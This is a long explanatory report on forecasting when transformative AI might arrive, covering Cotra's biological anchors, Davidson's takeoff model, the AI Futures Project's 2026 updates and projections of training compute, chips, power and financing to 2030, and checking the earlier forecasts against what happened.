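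There are also ways to shorten a horizon. People can rate a model's actions right away, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth today instead of waiting for the dentist's checkup. Developers can break a long decision into short reasoning steps that a model can learn separately. Skills learned over minutes may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, and a match lasts about twenty, but the program still beat human players because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

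Real training would mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the data is used for one-second skills, the same share of what remains for ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. An 80% share gives an average horizon of about 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training compute. No experiment available in 2020 could show which share was closer to the truth.

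### The genome and evolution anchors

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list every synapse. Evolution therefore selected among compact sets of instructions for growing brains, and perhaps engineers could search for such instructions too. Cotra replaces the 3 × 10^14 parameters with 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte of the genome, and keeps the brain-like running speed. She sets the horizon at one to 32 years because natural selection depends on how organisms fare over their whole lives.

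Cotra doubted that anybody could design such a network soon. It would do millions of FLOP per parameter at each step, compared with 1 to 100 for ordinary networks, and nobody knows how to build a compact recipe that develops into a capable brain. The video game example is also evidence against the genome anchor. If a mouse's genome set the number of data points, training the game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and researchers had already tried to build similar systems without success. Cotra found the genome more useful for guessing how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons, and gave the anchor a 10% weight.

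The evolution anchor adds up everything that nervous systems have computed since they first appeared, roughly 600 million years or 10^16 seconds ago. For most of that time the typical animal was tiny. Cotra assumes 10^21 animals alive at any moment, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, at 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The worms contribute more to this total than humans do. Seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and humans have existed for only a tiny part of the period.

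Engineers should be able to use less computation than evolution did. Natural selection is noisy, since a good learner can still die young, and nobody chose the size of animal populations to save computation. AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than all those animals used in one second. Cotra still left the figure at 10^41, partly to make up for things she hadn't counted, such as the evolution of the cells that came before neurons.

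### The forecast made in 2020

Cotra gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected tricks like human feedback to shorten a natural horizon of months or years by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Adding up the weights, starting from the anchor that requires the least compute, gives 35% before the medium horizon and 65% once it is included. She was open about how much of this was intuition and wrote that other people's weights might reasonably differ.

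At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run of 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $300 quadrillion in 2020, over three thousand times world output that year. To estimate when such a run would become affordable, Cotra projected how quickly algorithms would reduce the requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would spend. For each possible requirement, her date for transformative AI is the first year somebody can afford it. For requirements above the evolution anchor, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

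In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalled that her method had given transformative AI a probability of about 15% by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* called the method the best available for this purpose but warned that it had little history. Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later found that she had greatly underestimated it.

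### Letting AI speed up AI research

Cotra's projections left out a feedback loop. Before AI can do everything people do, it will be able to do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms, which should speed up later advances.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, described a framework inspired by Cotra's in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. In this framework, AI becomes steadily more capable as developers use more training compute and improve their algorithms. Once AI can do part of the research, it contributes to those improvements.

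The model in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do practically all of them. He admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI at the end point than at the starting point, and Davidson calls its size very uncertain.

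As a made-up example of the loop, suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, so crossing it takes four years. If AI doubles the pace of growth after two years, the rest takes one year instead of two, and the total falls to three. The loop also makes errors in the training requirement matter less. A requirement ten times higher than expected adds a year at the old pace and six months at the new one.

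Davidson also separates being able to do a task from automating it. A company might train a model that can do every office job and still lack the chips to run enough copies, so his main results account for the compute needed to run models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% of jobs and would be well beyond human ability within another year. This forecast covers how long the change would last once it was under way, and its starting date still depends on how much training human-level AI needs.

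### Reading the requirement from AI's own progress

By 2026, forecasters had years of measurements of capable AI systems and could extrapolate from those without a brain estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this in its AI Futures Model, released around the beginning of 2026.

Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model first used results from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, to estimate how much effective compute this takes. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks, measured by how long those people take, that it completes half the time. This differs from Cotra's horizon length, which describes training. The forecasters choose a time horizon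 long enough for an Automated Coder and extend the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce it.

Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference to the compute requirement. Suppose that the time horizon doubles whenever effective compute triples, and that an Automated Coder needs a time horizon a thousand times longer than today's. That takes ten doublings, or about 59,000 times as much effective compute. Five more doublings would raise the requirement to about 14 million times as much. But if each doubling requires 10% less growth on a logarithmic scale than the one before, the original ten require only about 1,300 times as much.

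AI Futures Project's forecasts shifted to earlier dates during the year. Its April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters and a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Researchers also disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would keep getting easier. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, which it preferred.

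Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 and extrapolate the rest. If uplift were 1.5 and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, it would be 8 after two years, for an uplift of 9. The forecasters extend the trend until uplift reaches the level they expect from an Automated Coder. Uplift is closer to the milestone than task length is, but measuring it relies on people's own judgments of how much AI helps them, which may be too high.

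### The November 2026 forecast

Three months later METR published an estimate of how much faster AI was improving at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). On an index that combines scores from many tests, Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

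METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Progress was 1.9 times the old rate, or 0.9 above it, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7. By that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. This takes more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on experiments, which need chips, and more productive employees don't give a company more chips.

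In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts within days. They focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they define roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They used several methods to estimate when it would arrive.

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
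| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report from AI | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

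All the forecasters concluded that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers chose to slow down substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Such AI goes beyond human level, so their forecast implies at least the same chance of human-level AI by then.

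The earliest date in the table is the least reliable. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up means forecasting from a small, unusual part of the model's results. When the forecasters also required runs to show a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

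The other four methods are not independent of one another. Several extend recent trends at Anthropic, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other evidence. METR described the 80% as a guess. Applying the same share to its alternative speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9 would mean that AI was making progress from 1.08 to 2.5 times as fast. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this, as 凤凰网 noted.

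Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't work on the report, has also turned to measurements of progress. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had already reached it. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

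## Projecting how much compute will be available

After estimating how much compute it would take to train human-level AI, a forecaster must project how much compute developers will be able to buy each year.

### The supply formula

The projection multiplies spending on chips by the performance each dollar buys and by the length of the training run, with a correction for utilisation:

training FLOP = dollars spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of training × utilisation

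Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on H100s at $34,000 each. That buys about 29,000 chips, with a combined peak speed of 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Three months of training at 40% utilisation would provide about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

Multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same run would count as 8 × 10^26 effective FLOP after two years.

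Researchers can estimate performance per dollar from chip sales and specifications, but developers often keep the size of their training runs secret. Epoch AI uses published figures where it can and otherwise estimates the compute. It considers its best-documented estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and its most speculative ones only to within a factor of 30.

The growth rate of training compute is more certain than the estimate for any single run. A threefold error in the estimate for the latest run would change an annual growth rate measured over six years by only about 20%. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold.

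### Why the growth rates differ

The first four rates below come from Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. The last two come from an earlier Epoch AI analysis of how long training runs last.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model, since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Cost of training one | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
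| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Length of a frontier training run, since 2020 | 1.4× | 6.8 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× (range 2× to 6×) | 2.1 years |

These rates are consistent with each other. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the biggest cloud companies increase their capital spending by about 70% a year. Each dollar also buys 49% more performance each year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is about 2.5, the growth in computing power sold. The cost of a frontier training run grows 3.5 times a year, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5, the growth in its compute. The 3.5 already includes the growth in run length, because a longer run uses the chips for longer and so costs more.

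The compute used per training run is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year, and the rest comes from each run using a larger share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue indefinitely.

The right rate depends on the question. A forecaster projecting how much training the largest models will get would start from 5×. The number of copies of a model that the world could run depends on total chip capacity, so 2.5× is more relevant. Someone with a fixed budget, such as a university that hopes to run a brain emulation, benefits only from the 1.49×. A million dollars buys about 29 H100s today, and at that rate it would buy the equivalent of about 145 in four years.

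The 1.49× rate is based on only about three years of data. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The earlier analysis used 1.35× a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes nearly eight years.

Growth in chip capacity may also be slowing. Capacity grew about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales took off. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

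### The largest training run in late 2026

The largest training run in Epoch AI's published summary was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the summary probably predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) reported that Astra was OpenAI's largest training project so far and used more than 100,000 chips at a data centre in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them as Blackwell chips.

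OpenAI gave the number of chips but no FLOP figure, so the total takes some guesswork. A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them trained for three months at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 7.9 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10^26 FLOP

With 8-bit numbers, the total would be about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. A longer run would also raise it. In the online discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, one participant used similar assumptions to estimate about 10^27 FLOP for the leading models of early 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos.

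If Astra took 10^27 FLOP, it was somewhat behind the trend. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 in July 2025 would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. But a factor of three is within the error of these estimates, and flagship models don't always follow the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5.

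An even larger run may already be under way. 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2 in April. Grok 5, which Elon Musk had planned to release early in the year, was still not out in December. Even the largest data centre doesn't devote all its chips to one model. For example, SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing that uses about 325,000 Nvidia chips.

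### Two projections to 2030

The fast projection below starts from 10^27 FLOP in September 2026 and keeps the current growth rate of 5× a year. In the slow projection, growth drops immediately to 2.5× a year, the rate for all new chips.

| September | At 5× a year | At 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^27 |
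| 2029 | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | 6 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^28 |

The slow projection looks achievable with hardware already planned. A nine-month run of 4 × 10^28 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs about 4 million H100-equivalents. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028.

The fast projection needs about 66 million AI chips, more than three times as many as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, 66 million would be about 8% of all AI chips at the end of 2029. Astra used about 1% of the AI chips that existed in mid-2026.

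To compare these figures with Cotra's biological anchors, we have to convert them to effective compute with 2020 as the base year. Threefold annual progress over ten years multiplies compute by about 59,000. That puts the fast projection at about 4 × 10^34 effective FLOP in 2030, slightly above the median for her medium-horizon anchor. The slow projection comes to about 2 × 10^33, just below her genome anchor.

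This comparison depends far more on algorithms than on chips. The two projections differ only 16-fold in physical compute, but the multiplier from algorithmic progress is about 1,000 if algorithms improve twofold a year and 60 million if they improve sixfold a year. Past estimates of algorithmic progress have been badly wrong.

### How long a training run can usefully last

A developer who starts a training run early gets more training time but has to use older chips and algorithms. If the run would exceed a certain length, the developer does better to wait and start with improved chips and algorithms.

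Suppose the finishing date is fixed and chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G each year. A run of T years starts T years before the finish, so its effective compute is proportional to:

T × G^(−T)

This is largest when T = 1 / ln G. With algorithms improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, G is about 4.05, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 language models and expects frontier training runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×.

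Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster or by training one model across several sites. The limit also depends on how fast algorithms improve. At 16× a year, the low end of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate, the best length for a training run would be under four months, and some developers may already have exceeded that.

### How many of the world's chips the leading laboratories can use

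Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers were using in December 2025:

- OpenAI: 1.7 million H100-equivalents
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.0 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

That totals about 6 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation. The estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which also use their chips to serve cloud customers and to choose what to show people online.

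OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of that stock and kept growing 4× a year while the total grew 3×, they would have about 80% within five years. Their growth could slow sooner because other developers want those chips too.

After that, the leading laboratories' compute could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep up 4× growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Even doubling would raise spending from about $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically.

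A laboratory could make its biggest training run several times larger without any new chips, but it would have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers. OpenAI used about half its computing in 2025 to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of the research and development computing at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

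### Power, memory and packaging

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of power. This ratio had grown by roughly a third a year since 2023. If it keeps growing at that rate, the 66 million H100-equivalents in the fast projection would need about 23 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all AI computing in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts.

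Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued from Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the record would reach about 6 million in January 2028, but the largest site known to be planned for that date is Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a bigger one would probably have to be under construction already. Developers could still link several sites or expand existing ones.

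Land with a large power connection and the necessary permits is scarce. For one expansion, Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack used five sites with different developers rather than wait for one company to prepare them all. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with an analyst named Patel, is more optimistic about electricity. Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts a year from gas plants, restarted nuclear reactors and grid upgrades. That would be enough for the fast projection's largest run, though the rest of the industry would need power too.

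Patel expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, to be worse than any shortage of processors or power. Manufacturers also have to mount this memory close to the processor, which takes specialised packaging equipment. A shortage of the memory or the equipment could hold up finished chips even when factories can make enough processors.

The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that supply is tight. But production was still growing fast in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the computing power Broadcom had shipped the quarter before. Memory and packaging were not yet preventing rapid growth at Broadcom, though one strong quarter can't rule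 out a shortage later.

### Paying for it

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing can cost up to $50 billion. At that price, the 23 gigawatts for the fast projection would cost more than $1 trillion, about as much as the industry's capital spending in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion in November 2025, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt since raised for the expansion, with about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs and $15 billion for building the five data centres.

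Most of this borrowing relied on backing from larger companies. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres' rent. Investors lent another $4.5 billion for chips without Broadcom's protection, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The rate was higher partly because these investors would be repaid last.

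Rising revenue makes it easier to borrow more. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Broadcom and its financial partners have designed an arrangement to support more than 20 gigawatts for several laboratories through 2028.

An article in The Information about a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI computing describes capital as the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, which would require nearly $7 trillion. The executives have to raise such money themselves, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in attracting investors. Epoch AI's figures partly support their concern. In June 2026, it found that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the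 cash from their operations by the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing or new investment.

If spending per training run stopped growing, runs could still get larger as chips improved. With performance per dollar rising 1.49× a year, the largest run would grow from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to about 5 × 10^27 in 2030. On the fast projection, developers would reach that size in 2027.

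## Testing the forecasts against what happened

Cotra made her projections in 2020, so there are now six years of results to compare them with. Checking each input separately helps because one wrong input can shift the final date by decades, and two errors that cancel can make a poor forecast look good.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, scored Cotra's inputs in February 2026. He took his figures from John Crox, who had compared Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson came close on how much developers would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Both left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

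### Spending, price and run length

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar lists Cotra's assumptions as doubling and halving times. A quantity that doubles every d years grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) each year. For example, if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before.

| Input | Cotra's growth per year | Observed growth per year |
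|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | 2.2× to 2.7× until 2025, then 1.4× | 3.5× |
| Compute per dollar | 1.3× | 1.35× to 1.5× |
| Length of the run | not modelled separately | 1.4× (already included in the cost) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2× to 1.4× | 3× |

The first range comes from two points in Cotra's forecast, in which the largest training run costs $20 million at the end of 2020 and $1 billion in 2025. Excluding the growth in run length reduces the observed 3.5× to 2.5×, which is within her range.

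Her inputs also imply a figure for physical compute. She started from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and two halvings of the price by 2025 make that 4 × 10^17:

$1 billion × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

Cotra's rates imply training compute for 2025 close to the 5 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4. For 2026 they imply about 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with roughly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

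This close match is partly luck. An H100 that costs $34,000 and runs for four years at 40% utilisation delivers about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, ignoring electricity and buildings. That is nearly four times what Cotra expected for 2025. At that price, the chips for Grok 4's training would have cost about $340 million, roughly a third of her $1 billion figure.

Most of the error in Cotra's price forecast came from her starting point. In 2022 she raised her 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar because the newest chips were two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used, big companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and developers were using more of their chips' capacity.

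Other forecasters did much worse on spending, even with two more years of evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. About 30 of them answered the questions on compute. Their median forecast was $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024, with spending then doubling every 8.4 years. Hadshar notes that, by Epoch AI's estimates, the cost had already passed $35 million by 2023. Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model moves its median date from about 2050 to about 2090.

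### Where the low estimate of algorithmic progress came from

Cotra's main source on algorithms was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained later image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and counted the FLOP this took. A 2019 model called EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models in the study, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7× a year.

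Cotra thought this was too fast for transformative AI. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody can measure progress on a transformative model before one exists. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve only every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, which means falling by a factor of about 1.3 a year.

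Over ten years, a gain of 1.3× a year compounds to 14-fold, 1.7× to about 180-fold and 3× to 59,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3× and 3×, and the measurements she started from account for the rest.

Alexander blames the choice of task used to measure algorithmic progress. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found many of the available ways to do it with less compute.

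Suppose an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a low score and 10,000 to reach a high one, while a new method needs 50 and 100. Measured at the low score, the gain is twofold, but someone working at the frontier gets a hundredfold gain. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, partly fits this pattern. It does better than older designs in large models but worse in small ones, so a test that stops at a modest score can miss most of its advantage.

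There were hints of faster progress at the time. Hernandez and Brown had themselves measured faster gains for some transformers and some systems that learn by trial and error. But Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure algorithmic progress, a 2013 report by Katja Grace, which mostly covered other kinds of software.

Cotra's objection also applies to the newer figure. The 3× comes from language models, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for transformative AI has fallen at the same rate.

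### How the growth rate changes the date

With a constant growth rate, the time to reach a given amount of effective compute is:

years = log(requirement ÷ starting compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Astral Codex Ten gives Cotra's median requirement as 10^35 FLOP, about 330 billion times as much.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Year that training reaches 10^35 FLOP |
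|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates from 2025 | 2.4× | 2050 |
| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 3.1× | 2043 |
| The total Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson | 3.6× | 2041 |
| Cotra's rates, with algorithms at 3× | 5.6× | 2035 |
| Epoch AI's rates, as Alexander gives them | 10.7× | 2031 |

Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress makes the forecast date 15 years earlier. An error in a growth rate compounds, so it affects the forecast more than an error in a fixed quantity. Assuming growth of 1.3× a year when the true rate is 3× makes the estimate of effective compute too low by a factor of 150 after six years and more than 4,000 after ten.

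Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6× a year and that it actually improved 10.7×. The first number looks like a mistake, since he also gives 3.6× as the observed growth in physical compute alone. The increase from GPT-3 to about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra supports that observed figure, as it also works out at roughly 3.6× a year. But Cotra's own inputs multiply to about 2.4×, which explains most of the nine-year gap between the table's 2041 and her published median of about 2050.

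Her projection also slowed over time. She capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, which her spending path reaches in the early 2040s. She also capped algorithmic gains, at 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and 1,000-fold for the medium horizon. The medium-horizon requirement halves every two years, so it reaches its cap after 20 years. After that, growth comes only from cheaper chips and a larger economy, at a combined rate of about 1.36× a year. A tenfold gain then takes seven and a half years, compared with about one year at 10.7× a year.

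Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress now look much too low. Threefold progress each year for six years comes to about 730-fold, well past the 100-fold she allowed for two of her anchors by 2100 and close to the 1,000-fold she allowed for the medium horizon.

### Davidson's model with newer numbers

Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy in the early 2040s. According to Astral Codex Ten, the same model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Crox calculated that raising the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5× a year to about 12× moved the model's date from 2040 to late 2034, so faster growth accounts for only part of the change.

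The rest came from a lower compute requirement. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Counting up from the 2024 systems, Crox got a requirement of 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP instead of Davidson's 10^36. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030 after allowing for a slowdown in compute growth.

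The 2.5% figure is a judgement, since nobody has measured it directly, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. His conservative scenario starts from 1%, assumes a wider gap and slower growth, and reaches full automation in the mid-2030s. In his aggressive scenario, which starts from 10%, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which will not happen.

### Whether the brain says anything about AI

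The argument over Cotra's method mattered in practice. Alexander noted in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, that Open Philanthropy, which commissioned her report, had about $20 billion to give away.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the whole approach was mistaken. In his view, engineers don't have to build AI the way evolution built brains, so they can't infer how much computation they will need from the amount a brain uses. The amount they need depends on what they know, and a new idea can change it abruptly. Alexander compares this to aviation, where nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920. Forecasters could not have used a smooth trend in the cost of engines to predict when that would change.

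Earlier forecasts based on the brain have a mixed record. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 and later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Moravec's first date was wrong, while Kurzweil's and Legg's are close to what many forecasters now expect.

The anchors can also be partly tested. With algorithmic efficiency tripling each year for six years, GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is roughly 70 times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, yet the world economy is not growing at 30% a year. This counts against the lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of only 5%.

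Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out too, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and by early 2026 was managing tasks that take hours. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizons describe training, and a model trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks. The anchor's median is also still out of reach at 10^31 FLOP, about 14 times Astra's total. If algorithms had improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, Astra would already have passed it, so whether Astra has passed it depends on a growth rate that researchers still dispute.

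AI's abilities at this level of compute give Yudkowsky some support. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI can now often complete very large software projects when the results are easy to check. By the threefold estimate, AI reached this ability with less effective compute than the short-horizon anchor's median. Either algorithms have improved faster than estimated, or large software projects take less computation than a comparison with the brain suggests.

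The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, that Cotra's result depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long trend of computing getting cheaper. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even repeating all of evolution becomes affordable, and the choice of anchor hardly matters. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model was useful once this one was granted. Computing prices then fell about as fast as Cotra assumed, but her forecast for algorithms proved wrong. Nostalgebraist had remarked in passing that this forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers.

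The compute requirement could matter just as much. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her estimates of it span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expresses doubt that her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Effective compute takes about 53 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude at 2.4× a year, but only 19 years at 10.7×. A mistake about the requirement therefore shifts the forecast by fewer years when growth is faster, though 19 years is still a wide range.

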